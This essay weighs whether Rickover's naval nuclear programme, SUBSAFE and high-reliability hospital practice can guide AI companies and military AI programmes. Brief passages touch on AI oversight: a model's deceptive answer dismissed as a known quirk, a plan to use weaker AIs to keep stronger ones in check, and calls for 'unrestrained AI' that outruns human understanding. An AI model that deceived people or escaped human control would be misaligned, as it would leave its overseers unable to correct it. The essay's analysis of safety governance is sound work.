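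Ding's last case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, went well. The Air Force planned flights with a program from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which worked in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The number of flights overloaded the program, but the team made several repairs within 12 hours with users' help. The airlift moved more than 120,000 people. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and that a mistake would have had milder consequences than a mistaken missile launch.

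The study lacks an example of a system that contractors built by the waterfall method and that then ran safely for years. Aegis after 1988 may be one. Scharre reports that nothing like the Vincennes shootdown had happened again in almost thirty years, which suggests that better crews can make up for a poor start. But he also lists software among the things the Navy improved, so the record cannot show how much the crews contributed.

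Ding's argument most undermines the idea that a well-run organization can make a badly designed system safe. In his second lesson, Dietterich asks whether a police force is reliable enough to use face recognition. Ding would also ask who wrote the software and whether any officer saw it before the design was final. A frontier AI company has one advantage over Raytheon, because it often runs its own models and can learn from users within hours.

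The criticism largely doesn't apply to SUBSAFE, whose controls begin with the design and the supplier's contract, long before a crew takes over. But SUBSAFE's re-entry control, which requires paperwork and signatures for every later job on a certified part, conflicts with Ding's remedy. Ding wants developers to revise software quickly as users report problems, though he doubts that this suits systems such as nuclear command and control. An AI company that revised its model every week would be roughly following Ding's recommendation, but under a rule like SUBSAFE's it would also have to renew its certification every week.

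## Rickover as a model for building a government AI programme

Scharre and Dietterich cite the Navy as an example of how to run a dangerous technology safely, while other writers cite it as an example of how to get a new technology built. These writers are mainly interested in Rickover, who took nuclear propulsion from a proposal to a working submarine in under eight years, even though much of the government doubted it could work.

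### A Rickover for naval AI

Two serving officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, made this case in *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, published in War on the Rocks. McLemore had flown in early-warning aircraft and Jimenez had served in nuclear submarines. Both were then analysts on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. The article probably dates from the second half of 2018, since it describes the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded that June, as still taking shape.

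Their complaint is that the Navy treats AI as a research topic. Its projects are small and slow, and they lose budget contests with older weapons. McLemore and Lauzen (2018), in *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence in Naval Warfare*, put the Navy's latest budget request for AI and rapid prototyping together at $62.5 million. No officer answered to the Chief of Naval Operations for getting AI into use. Yet in 1947 the Navy had no nuclear-trained submariners, nuclear industry or nuclear shipyards, and by January 1955 USS Nautilus was under way on nuclear power. McLemore and Jimenez think an office like Naval Reactors could do as much for AI weapons, and they borrow five of its features:

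| Feature | Under Rickover | In the proposed AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| One accountable leader | Rickover, a captain when he started | An officer with technical and combat experience, willing to push hard, perhaps quite junior |
| Authority from outside the Navy | A second post at the Atomic Energy Commission | A signed agreement with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Navy offices inside it |
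| Control over people | Rickover chose who entered | The leader controls structure, training and admissions |
| Operator training | Nuclear Power School, then a specific plant | Basic theory of AI, then a specific system |
| Rewards for staying | "Nuke pay" | Special pay, bonuses and faster promotion |

This is more specific than most appeals to Rickover. Much of the article's argument depends on the comparison, because without the naval history the article would ask for a new office with a strong head but have no example of such an office succeeding.

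McLemore and Jimenez argue mostly about speed, and they address safety through training and military oversight. They want operators to reject "blind trust of algorithms" and to know enough theory to judge the alternatives in an emergency. They want military officers in positions of public trust, not the companies that build the weapons, to oversee them. But they don't want rigid procedures. They write that switching off an AI system in a confused situation may be the best way to avoid killing friends and civilians, but that in a fight it may not be the safest course overall. This is a fair point, and Thresher illustrates it, because her reactor shut down when she most needed propulsion.

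McLemore went further at a conference described in the U.S. Naval War College's *US Naval War College Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. He said that slowing a system down until people can understand it may give an opponent the advantage, and that some situations may call for "unrestrained AI", which decides faster than a human can follow. Rickover's office would have been very unlikely to accept a reactor that ran too fast for people to understand.

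The article also cites the Navy's safety record as 6,200 reactor-years "without a single radiological incident". This is a stronger claim than the Navy's own, which is about reactor accidents. McLemore and Jimenez say a naval AI programme could learn from the programme behind this record, but they leave out most of the practices that might explain it, including the written dissents, the representatives in the shipyards and the responsibility for each reactor until its disposal. They do analyse how the programme was organized, but their comparison on safety is mostly rhetorical.

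Other military writers used the same example. Hilger (2018) called nuclear propulsion a compelling case study for the development of AI, in an essay arguing that real revolutions in warfare come from joining a technology to a new doctrine. In *Can Warfighters Remain the Masters of AI?*, published in War on the Rocks around 2019, two retired officers, Harrison Schramm and Jeff Kline, asked for "a single strong personality" like Rickover. They were mainly worried about education, because the Navy was losing officers who understood statistics and programming and often penalized those who took time away from their usual careers to learn. They thought it would have been folly to stop educating nuclear engineers while introducing Nautilus, and that the Navy was making roughly the same mistake with AI.

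### What Rickover had to work with

McLemore and Jimenez admit two large obstacles. Companies compete hard for people with AI skills, so the Navy would have to train its own and keep them with interesting problems as well as money. They also expect private companies to lead AI innovation "for the foreseeable future". They recommend partnerships with industry, but they doubt that officers would learn much from working at companies, which don't face the bureaucratic obstacles that hold up AI in the Pentagon.

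McLemore and Jimenez don't ask how far Rickover's success depended on the government controlling the technology. Rickover explained this in a 1954 speech at the Naval Postgraduate School, which the policy researcher Charles Yang has published with a commentary in *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship*. By law, the Atomic Energy Commission controlled all atomic energy work, and the Navy could do none without its permission. Rickover spent about a year manoeuvring to get a post there. The post gave him the use of the Commission's two best reactor laboratories and access to its money, which paid for nearly everything in the early years and for about 75 per cent of research and development in 1954. McLemore and Jimenez quote the speech on the programme's value as a model for later projects, but they do not use the passage on the Commission's legal monopoly.

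The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had nothing comparable to offer. It couldn't forbid a company from training a model, and an engineer who disliked the Navy's terms could go to a firm that didn't need the Navy. Rickover did have to compete for his contractors' attention, because General Electric cared more about making plutonium and designing a civilian reactor. But the government was involved in those projects too, and no company was selling a better submarine reactor.

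Schramm and Kline come closer to this difference when they note that AI does not need the physical safeguards that radioactive materials do. They conclude that the Navy can educate its AI officers in existing schools. But the same difference would deprive an official in charge of naval AI of a source of power that Rickover had. The state controlled nuclear materials because they were dangerous and could be guarded, and much of Rickover's power came from that control.

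McLemore and Jimenez also don't say how long their leader should stay. Rickover thought long tenure was essential. He kept his project officers in place for four, five or seven years, or as long as the job needed, and told an audience in 1954 that it was "futile" to expect a real contribution from someone who took over a highly technical project and left after two or three. Under the Navy's usual rotation, a new Rickover would leave at about the time they had learned the job.

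Another difficulty is that nobody picked Rickover the way the article recommends. According to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, Rickover came back from a year at Oak Ridge, the wartime atomic site in Tennessee, to find another captain in charge of nuclear matters. His chief kept him on as a special assistant with no staff or authority. Rickover and his former Oak Ridge colleagues then drafted the letter in which the Chief of Naval Operations, Chester Nimitz, told the Secretary of the Navy that the service needed a nuclear submarine. Rickover spent two months taking the letter from office to office, adjusting it to satisfy each one. When the Commission still resisted, he gathered letters from two cabinet secretaries within 48 hours. Finally, he told his chief that the bureau could not have two people in charge of nuclear power and would have to get rid of one of them.

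In the 1954 speech Rickover called an official authorization a "hunting license". He said that the senior people who sign such papers don't write them, and that the government issues more licences than there are deer. McLemore and Jimenez want the Chief of Naval Operations to authorize the programme and then look for someone to lead it. They also name no particular weapon for it to build, whereas Rickover had settled on a submarine and a water-cooled reactor before he had any authority. His history suggests that it would be better to find an officer who already has a project and keeps pestering people about it than to create a post and fill it with someone energetic.

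### What the Navy did instead

In 2022 the Pentagon merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a new office under a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. In November 2026, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that this office had become the Super Intelligence Office, and that experts want it to tell the public as much as its predecessor did. An agreement signed in 2018 would have had to survive both reorganizations. It could have survived them, as Naval Reactors survived when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, but by then Naval Reactors had a fleet to run and strong allies in Congress.

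The military oversight that the article called for has also been thin. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports, citing Congress's auditors, that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

The Navy did create a post with a similar title, and Brett Vaughan, a civilian, became its Chief AI Officer in December 2019. According to a magazine profile, *US Navy* (2022), he also kept an earlier job managing AI projects at the Office of Naval Research. Like Rickover, Vaughan held two posts, but both were in the Navy, so neither gave him authority from outside it. The Chief AI Officer sat within the Navy's digital transformation office. Schramm and Kline had warned against almost exactly this, treating AI as a "big computery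 thing" that belongs with the IT department. Vaughan described the job as covering AI anywhere in the service, whereas Rickover began with a single submarine, and people could see whether it worked.

By July 2026 the Department of the Navy's Chief Data and AI Officer had led the writing of a new strategy. According to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), the strategy is meant to speed up the most promising projects and to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". Rickover did the reverse, taking the pink copies of his staff's papers home every night, drafts included, and telling officers who protested that it was up to them to know more about their own shops than he did.

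In early 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, was still "not satisfied with where we are in our AI journey", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy CNO is ‘all ahead flank’ on AI*. The closest match to the hard-driving official in the 2018 article may now be Owen West, who works outside the Navy. In October 2026 he took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, to help steer a new autonomous-warfare effort called AutoWarCom. *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026) reports that West answers directly to the defence secretary.

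The Navy never tried the full plan, so its slow progress is weak evidence of whether the plan would have worked. McLemore and Jimenez were right that a service with AI projects everywhere might still have nobody who had to deliver one.

### Yang on Rickover the administrator

Charles Yang has done more than any other recent writer to bring Rickover back into policy debates. Yang founded the Center for Industrial Strategy, a think tank, after two years advising the Energy Department on AI and supply chains. Yang used outside funding to digitize more than 1,800 pages of Rickover's speeches, memos and testimony, and published several essays in 2025 on how Rickover worked.

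Yang's main lesson in *Rickover's Lessons* is that a government office can push industry only if its own staff understand the technology. Rickover required each officer and engineer he hired to follow an 854-hour study plan in metallurgy, physics and chemistry. He also helped set up a school at Oak Ridge that trained about 100 graduates a year, including contractors' employees. To keep his representatives at contractors' sites from getting too close to the contractors, he told one not to let even the families' dogs make friends.

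Yang's best example is zirconium, a metal that could contain reactor fuel without absorbing too many neutrons. By 1949 the world had produced only a tiny amount of it in pure form. The Atomic Energy Commission invited companies to make it, but they could not increase production fast enough. After a year's delay, Rickover got permission for his own laboratory at Bettis, run by Westinghouse, to make the metal and for the Bureau of Mines to purify it. He asked for commercial bids only once the process worked. When the Secretary of the Navy later asked Westinghouse how it had managed this, the company answered that Rickover had made them do it.

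This lesson would transfer better than Yang's others to a government AI programme, because an agency that can't judge a contractor's work has to take the contractor's word for it. Following it would also be expensive. Rickover said in 1954 that his headquarters needed scientists and engineers "just as competent" as those in the field, and AI companies pay such people extremely well.

Yang admires Rickover and relies heavily on the idea that everything depends on finding the right people. In one story, a candidate said he liked hiking, and Rickover told him to climb "Goat Mountain" by the next morning. The candidate got the job by jumping into a zoo enclosure and climbing the goats' artificial peak. The story gives little idea of how well Rickover's method worked. In the 1954 speech, Rickover said that about 60 per cent of the officers he chose turned out well, which means about four in ten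 disappointed him. He thought 20 per cent would be very good in industry. He offered no evidence for either number.

None of these essays applies Rickover's methods to AI, so anyone who cites them in favour of a Rickover for AI is making that connection themselves. *Rickover's Lessons* is about industrial policy and mentions AI only in the note on its author. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* is about civil service reform, and criticizes both those who expect too much from changing procedures and those who want to dismiss large numbers of officials. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Reindustrializing America*, the essay that launched the digitized papers, mentions shipyards, energy and military technology with civilian uses. The long history of Nautilus comes closest, because it ends by recommending Rickover's example to people interested in "governing dual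 use technologies". AI is an obvious candidate, but Yang does not name it. Yang writes about AI elsewhere, in posts such as "Everyday AI" on the newsletter *Rough Drafts*, but apparently keeps the two subjects apart.

Readers of *Rickover's Lessons* offered some corrections in the comments on ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published it. A former nuclear submariner simply endorsed Rickover's teaching on responsibility. Another reader, who had worked for the Energy Department in Idaho, apparently objected that the essay gave the wrong name for the agency that shares control of Naval Reactors, and that the agency builds bombs. The essay did get the name wrong, though Yang's longer history has it right. But the agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, also supports naval propulsion, and Williams, who runs it, counts Rickover among the chief architects of the nuclear age. A more useful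 comment pointed out that Rickover had three chains of command, not two, because he also had a place on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations. A single agreement with a Pentagon AI office looks even weaker by comparison.

Readers brought AI into the discussion of *Rickover's Lessons* (2025) on Hacker News. A former submarine electronics technician recalled training that started with basic algebra and went through atoms and transistors to the logic of a processor, so that a sailor could repair a circuit board at sea. He contrasted this with programmers who submit AI-written code they have not tested. A second former submariner agreed, and expected that many programmers would be unable to trace a fault in complex code. Their complaint is about people who use AI carelessly, but it also raises a problem for anyone who wants to train AI operators on the naval pattern. Nobody can yet explain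 a large AI model from the ground up, as a reactor can be explained to a sailor, so a course for its operators would have to teach them when to distrust it.

The technician also quoted Rickover on an admiral whose ships had engineering troubles and who had asked for a copy of one of Rickover's procedures. Rickover said the admiral wanted "a check off list, that he hoped would magically solve his problem". People who borrow from Naval Reactors could take this as a warning.

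### The builder and the controller

Rickover's writings support both a faster AI programme and a more tightly controlled one. In the 1954 speech, published by Yang, he sounds hostile to oversight. He called rules "the lowest common denominator of human behavior" and said that having three people check the work of one "is not control; it is systematic strangulation". He thought that strict organization prevents brilliant success as well as terrible failure. He told his audience with some pride that when the Commission cancelled a reactor project at Oak Ridge, his group had put the project's staff to work on a submarine reactor without Washington realizing it.

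Twenty-five years later he wrote an article on management for a government magazine, and Yang reprints it. Rickover said in the article that an independent source had to check his work, because even dedicated people make mistakes. He wanted people to put decisions in writing so that others could find the reasons years later. He wrote that the person in charge must face unwelcome facts and make changes "despite considerable costs and schedule delays".

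Some of the difference arises because Rickover was building in 1954 and running a fleet in 1979. He said in the speech that development is a search for things nobody knows yet, and no rule book covers that. The 1979 article also came out a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. But he was strict while he was building, too. In September 1954, six months after the speech, a steam pipe burst during tests on Nautilus. Inspectors found that it was welded pipe of a kind normally used for handrails, not the seamless pipe the design needed. Rickover had thousands of feet of piping torn out and replaced, at the height of the rush to finish the boat. He also set radiation limits for submariners much lower than he had to.

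Rickover's opinions changed less than his tone between 1954 and 1979. In 1954 he was already telling his staff that a subordinate who always agrees with the boss is useless, and in 1979 he was still complaining that the government had more managers and checkers than people doing the work. He welcomed checks by people who understood the work and would have to live with the result, but disliked them from people who lacked both that knowledge and that stake. In both texts he insists on technical knowledge, long service and one identifiable person in charge, writing in 1979 that "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible."

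Advocates of speed and advocates of control both find this last principle in Rickover, but it has a serious weakness, which is that the same person decides whether to hurry and whether to stop. Rickover's land-based prototype reactor first reached full power in the spring of 1953, and the plan was to run it for 48 hours. At the last minute he insisted on 96, enough for a submerged Atlantic crossing, to show people that the reactor was "not a toy". His team objected strongly. As Yang tells it, he said he would take full responsibility and ordered them to carry on, and the run went well.

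The test could have gone wrong, and Rickover's taking responsibility would not have helped the people in the building. The officer whom McLemore and Jimenez want would be in much the same position, with orders to field an AI weapon quickly and authority over the people best placed to object. Under SUBSAFE, which the Navy created ten years after that test, people who do not work for the programme manager have the power to refuse.

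## Raymond Arnold's essays on AI companies as high-reliability organizations

Rickover also appears in Raymond Arnold's *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), an essay aimed at the companies that build frontier AI. Arnold helps run LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI. He asks whether an AI company could become as dependable as a nuclear power station or an aircraft carrier, and calls the essay rough notes from a few hours' reading. He made more use of the idea in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), where he argues that AI companies are running out of time to change.

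In the first essay, Arnold names Rickover as a promising lead, links to a dissertation he had not read, and credits Rickover with the safety of the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. That is partly right, because Rickover's office was responsible for the carriers' reactors, which are part of the Navy's accident-free reactor record. But he did not run the flight deck, the other great danger on a carrier, where crews move aircraft near fuel and bombs. In January 1969 a rocket exploded on the deck of USS Enterprise, the first nuclear carrier, and the fire killed 28 people, but this doesn't count against Naval Reactors because it was not a reactor accident.

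In 2023 Arnold described an aircraft carrier as a power plant and an airport "staffed by 18 year olds with 6 months of training". This is a fair joke about the flight deck, but it leaves out the specialist schooling of the reactor operators. Someone who followed Arnold's lead would find two quite different sets of practices on the same ship. The difference matters because the Berkeley researchers who studied carriers mostly watched flight operations.

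Arnold borrows nothing from Rickover in either essay, and his argument would be the same without the naval reference. He suggests studying the naval record and admits that he hasn't done so yet, which makes him more candid than most writers who invoke it rhetorically.

### What a research company could copy

Most of Arnold's practical advice comes from Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected*, which sets out their five principles. He copied a summary of the book into an appendix, and when he posted it again in 2023 he warned that he did not expect all of it to suit an AI laboratory. LessWrong's topic page summary of his first essay explains that AI companies get different feedback and their people do different jobs.

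Slow feedback is the main obstacle. Carrier crews and hospital staff soon learn of many of their errors, because an aircraft misses its landing or a patient gets worse. A company could train a model with a dangerous flaw and see nothing wrong until long after release. Arnold adds that everyone in a hospital can see what is at stake and nobody there wants to kill a patient, whereas the ways an AI project might fail are less clear and potentially far worse.

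Judged by these two differences, preoccupation with failure and reluctance to simplify carry over best, because they concern how people interpret evidence, which researchers do every day. The book's example is NASA's habit of sorting shuttle faults into known "in-family" ones and new "out-of-family" ones. People played down the damage to Columbia because they classified it as a maintenance problem with the tiles. An AI company could make the same mistake by classifying a model's deceptive answer as a known quirk.

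The other three principles fit less well. The book's advice to carrier crews is to concentrate on the aircraft in front of them and not on the larger strategy. People who keep an AI service running could follow that advice, but for those deciding whether to train a more powerful model, the strategy is the dangerous part. Resilience means absorbing a crisis and learning from it, so it is little help if the first crisis leaves no chance to recover. Deference to expertise becomes awkward when the person who knows most about a risky project is the researcher who wants to continue it.

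Arnold thought aircraft design and dangerous biology might be closer comparisons. Aircraft designers, like AI researchers, make something new, while a carrier's crew operates something others have already designed and tested. Biologists who study dangerous viruses do research on things that could escape.

Arnold looked further into biology for the second essay and talked to someone who had worked in a laboratory. This person said that staff did as little safety work as they could get away with, and that their managers argued for the lowest safety category they could plausibly claim. Arnold thought AI companies were far behind even this standard. He also thought it fairly likely that a laboratory leak had caused the covid pandemic, which is still disputed, and concluded that biology's precautions were not enough.

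In notes added under the essay, Arnold reports that some laboratory rules are too strict for staff to take seriously, such as one requiring fifteen minutes of hand-washing after a spill. He would separate the rules that matter from those that only protect the institution from blame. SUBSAFE has done roughly this since 1963 by limiting its strictest rules to flooding and recovery from it.

The feedback objection is also weaker against Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE than against the flight deck. Naval Reactors has never had a reactor accident to learn from, so it studies blown fuses and loose wires. SUBSAFE requires evidence before a submarine dives, because a submarine that floods may be lost along with any evidence. Arnold could have used both as examples of how to work when feedback from disasters comes too late or not at all. An AI company would still have to decide which small faults are equivalent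 to a blown fuse, and there is no agreed list.

### The hospitals that reported zero

Arnold also chose Genesis Health System, a group of five hospitals based in Iowa, as an example of an ordinary organization that had made itself highly reliable. He reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. Cropper, Harb and colleagues (2018) describe its patient safety programme in *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system*.

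The programme had seven parts:

- safety rounds
- oversight teams
- short staff meetings called huddles
- safety coaches
- recognition for people who caught a mistake in time
- safety education
- a "red rule", which in hospitals usually means one that nobody may break, however rushed they are

Staff logged every unusual occurrence in a database. Risk specialists, the safety officer and the chief medical officer investigated. A committee drawn from several departments then evaluated the events, and the hospital looked for root causes. Cropper and colleagues plotted the number of serious events over time alongside the number of "safety success stories". Serious events fell as success stories rose, which they took as strong evidence that the programme had worked.

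Their abstract reports a "steady drop" over nine years but does not mention the figure of zero that appears in the group's publicity. MercyOne's *Awards, Honors and Accreditations* reports that Genesis had no serious safety events in fiscal years 2017, 2019 and 2020. It omits 2018, so there was probably at least one that year.

Arnold admits that he doesn't know what a "serious safety event rate" is. A Canadian hospital gives a definition in IWK's *Serious Safety Event Rate (SSER)*. A serious safety event is a departure from generally accepted standards that reaches a patient and causes moderate harm, severe harm or death. The rate is:

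serious safety events in the past 12 months ÷ adjusted patient days in the past 12 months × 10,000

Adjusted patient days measure how much care the hospital gave, with an allowance for outpatients. If Genesis counted in the same way, its graph leaves out patients who were harmed even though staff met the accepted standard, so somebody had to judge whether staff met it. Each point on the graph also covers a whole year, which makes the decline look smoother than it was.

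The people making those judgements had an interest in the result. Four of the five authors worked for Genesis. Cropper was its president and chief executive, according to Genesis Health System's 2022 announcement of his departure. The *River Cities' Reader*, a local paper, identifies Harb as Genesis's chief medical officer, one of the posts that investigated events. A third author, Patricia Said, became patient safety officer in 2015, and Genesis reached zero during her tenure, according to her official biography, Genesis Health System's *Patti Said*. None of this suggests dishonesty, but people find it easier to settle borderline cases favourably when the total is their own achievement.

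Serious events are also rare enough for luck to matter. *Descriptive Epidemiology of Safety Events at an Academic Medical Center* counted 31,817 reported events at one hospital over three years, of which only 0.1 per cent were serious. That was 3.5 for every 10,000 admissions, or about a dozen a year. A smaller hospital that averaged two a year would by chance have none in about one year in seven. Three such years out of four would be very unlikely, so if Genesis started from about two a year, its count did fall.

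The harm may not have fallen as much as the count. Managed Care's *Are We Finally Getting Serious About Medical Errors?* describes a study that used a standard tool to search hospital cases for signs of harm and found at least ten times as many serious events as the usual methods had. The finding also weakens Arnold's contrast between hospitals and AI, because hospitals can still miss most of their own mistakes even though they get clearer feedback than AI companies do.

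Cropper and colleagues mention no comparison group in their abstract, so other changes in medicine over those nine years could explain some of the drop. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The review *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* includes a veterans' hospital that introduced a similar programme and compared results from 2016 to 2018. Staff reported more minor events and fewer near misses, and their opinion of the hospital's safety culture improved, but the review found no significant change in events that killed or permanently injured someone. (It prints a p-value of .0168 for this, which would usually count as significant, so there may be a misprint.)

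Arnold wrote that he was not sure he believed the hospitals' claims, and that he was reading the graph optimistically. But the graph became the main evidence in his second essay.

### From a hospital graph to a deadline

Arnold's 2023 essay is about a plan he first heard from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and later saw in similar form from OpenAI. A company would build a fairly weak AI and use it to work out how to align a stronger one, meaning how to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. The company would repeat this with stronger AIs, step by step, using a collection of techniques to keep each generation in check. Arnold asks whether a real company would stop when a step looked unsafe, leaving aside whether the plan is technically possible.

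He gives several reasons to doubt it. Going slowly is annoying, and employees who don't believe in the danger will get around the rules, especially if they have seen pointless ones before. The signs that it is time to stop may be subtle, and people are bad at noticing things they don't want to see. A manager who halts a project has a team sitting idle and worrying about losing their jobs, which makes it harder to think. A researcher who disagrees with the pause can take what they know to a competitor.

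Arnold wants everyone with any power in the company, including senior engineers, to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. He writes that without this, the plan amounts to building the AI and causing a catastrophe.

Arnold uses the hospital graph as a rough lower bound on how long this change takes. By his reading, Genesis needed about eight years of comprehensive effort, in a field where people can see their mistakes and badly want to avoid them. An AI company would presumably find it harder. Arnold knew people who expected human-level AI in less than eight years, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given it a 50% chance by 2030. Arnold therefore argued that a company that was not already highly reliable had to begin at once.

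Change could take less than the eight years it took at one hospital group, though. If the decline was steady, patients were already safer well before the eight years were up. Genesis also had to change five hospitals, while some AI companies in 2023 had only a few hundred staff. The Navy acted faster, and had SUBSAFE and its certification criterion in place before the end of the year in which Thresher sank. But the disaster had given it an urgent reason to act, and its chain of command could order the change.

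Arnold would answer that he is talking about culture rather than procedure. He thinks people who follow only the letter of a process will cut corners, and SUBSAFE's bad years in the 1980s support him, since the rules were in place throughout. But those rules also gave auditors specific violations to find. A company with three years left could set up an office with the power to refuse a release and work on its culture afterwards.

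A change in culture may not last, either. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Reducing Serious Safety Events* (Ehret, Hemway and colleagues, 2025) reports that rates of serious safety events had risen at children's hospitals across the United States, largely because a surge of sick children sped up staff turnover. AI companies that hire quickly and lose people to rivals have constant turnover.

Arnold had discussed these organizational problems with researchers and middle managers at AI companies, who agreed that the problems were hard but seemed to feel less urgency than he did. He thought they ranked the work somewhere in their top seven priorities, and that it would not get done unless it was in the top three. He based this on a decade of trying to change how groups work, and conceded that he might not persuade anyone whose experience was different. He advised small companies to stay small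 until they had a good culture and a plan for keeping it as they grew. He offered to talk to anyone at an AI company who thought the subject was important but was stuck, and said he was considering making it his main project.

Arnold applied the same standard to his own workplace. When someone said they would trust Lightcone Infrastructure, the small organization behind LessWrong, to develop powerful AI, he replied that it was not a high-reliability organization. It had recently broken the site's front page with faulty code on Petrov Day, which commemorates a Soviet officer who correctly dismissed a false warning of nuclear attack. Arnold thought this was embarrassing but tolerable, because a broken website does little harm. The example illustrates how people who mean well and care about safety may still be unfit to run something dangerous.

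### What readers proposed

One reader thought it wasn't enough for reliability to be among a company's top three priorities, because if staff are told both to ship quickly and to be reliable, each goal becomes an excuse for neglecting the other. Arnold partly agreed. He thought a company could communicate only one top priority to its employees, but that a small group of leaders could keep a few more in mind.

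Another reader argued that only outside regulation makes organizations careful, and predicted that any company with a strong culture of responsibility would turn out to be answering to government rules. Arnold had less faith in regulation, and thought that even the best rules he could imagine, run by real bureaucracies, would fall short of what safe development needs.

A reader who did not mention the Navy made the suggestion closest to SUBSAFE. The reader explained that many regulated factories have a quality engineer whose only job is to check each proposed change against the rules, and who can block it. AI companies could hire such people from other industries, provided there were workable rules for them to enforce. This is much like re-entry control on a submarine, and it depends far less on what everyone else at the company believes.

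Another reply proposed chip design and self-driving cars as better models than carriers or hospitals. Companies in those fields often separate a product's designers from a larger team that tries to break it. The testers earn credit for finding important bugs, and senior managers review the evidence before release. A self-driving car may start in a few areas in good weather, and its makers widen the limits only after more testing. These fields fit AI research better than carriers do because they involve making new things. But chip testers have a specification to test against, and some critics object that nobody has one for safe behaviour in a general-purpose AI.

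In one comment, a reader asked whether AI companies could adopt the "stop work authority" found in some industries, under which any employee may halt unsafe work. Another comment quoted a guideline from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, which calls for developers to document in advance which situations would require a shutdown, who would carry it out and what would replace the lost service. A company that had done this would already have answers to several of Arnold's worries about idle teams and awkward conversations.

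One commenter warned against relying on training and good intentions. The commenter's wife had worked with the covid virus in a high-security laboratory, where staff trained for a month and had to pass an exam. According to the commenter, people still put off changing the filters and batteries in their protective suits, and worked through the night to finish experiments. The story is second-hand, but it describes the same complacency that the Navy's reviewers found in SUBSAFE.

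### Yudkowsky's stricter standard

Arnold's essays have a companion in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the document in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. He thought none existed. He grades projects on six dimensions:

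| Dimension | What Yudkowsky calls adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone up to the board understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Everyone accepts secrecy, and information stays with those who need it |
| Operational security | A major government could not quietly steal the code without unusual effort |
| Common good | Leaders have an explicit long-term commitment to humanity and put not destroying it first |
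| Alignment mindset | The technical lead can invent new safety measures and has almost unlimited influence |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

Arnold recommended the document to LessWrong's readers in 2022. He wrote that no existing AI company had adequate infrastructure for deploying AGI safely, and asked which improvements were achievable. His own essays try to answer that question, and they are more hopeful than Yudkowsky is. Yudkowsky doubts that any written scheme could let a talented programmer with "ordinary paranoia" succeed, because some of its ideas will prove wrong and someone will have to notice in time. In 2017 he thought only a handful of people, himself included, could lead the technical work.

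Yudkowsky's technical lead resembles Rickover, who also had deep knowledge, great power and little patience with people who lacked that knowledge. SUBSAFE's designers took the opposite approach and wrote the requirements down so that an ordinary inspector could enforce them against an impressive engineer. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can write such requirements for AGI, SUBSAFE offers little help with the central technical problem, though a company could still use its methods for narrower tasks such as controlling who can copy a model.

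The document's editors think AGI needs new methods, and they cite Luigi Cadorna as a warning. Cadorna, an Italian general in the First World War, kept ordering frontal attacks on machine guns because he did not see that war had changed. The comparison counts against borrowing practices from aircraft carriers and hospitals, but it doesn't show which of those practices would fail.

One reader pointed out that the secrecy Yudkowsky demands also has a drawback, because every extra person who understands a project might prevent a stupid mistake. Arnold wanted to know how a company would teach people to keep secrets. A commenter suggested a test in which the company promises someone in one section a bonus for getting confidential information out of a colleague in another, then sees whether the colleague reports them, merely refuses, or talks.

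## Achiam, Byrnes and Manheim on whether reliability practice can transfer to AI

Arnold looked to carriers and hospitals for ways to run a careful organization. Joshua Achiam and Steven Byrnes disagree about borrowing the methods engineers use to make machines work reliably. Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks that people worried about AI have foolishly rejected these methods. Byrnes, who researches AGI safety, replied in February 2026 with the LessWrong essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*

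Byrnes learned about such engineering from his colleagues at a research firm, where he was a physicist from 2015 to 2021. They worked on projects such as guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. His own job was early design and feasibility work, and he does not claim to be an expert.

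Byrnes discusses submarines but never mentions Rickover, Naval Reactors or SUBSAFE, and his example, missile guidance, falls outside both programmes. His argument still matters to anyone who wants to borrow from them, because certifying an AI model the way the Navy certifies a submarine requires someone to state what the model should do. Byrnes doubts that anyone can do this for AGI.

### Achiam's case for a specification

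Achiam wrote in March 2021 that if AI developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions, "we'll get there". He called the wholesale rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. He meant people who fear that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably final, and he counts himself among them. The remarks are quoted in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a long review of his statements by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

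In 2022 he asked for a specification of how an AI should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable. He imagined it running to hundreds of pages, and he regretted that almost nobody in AGI alignment thought this important.

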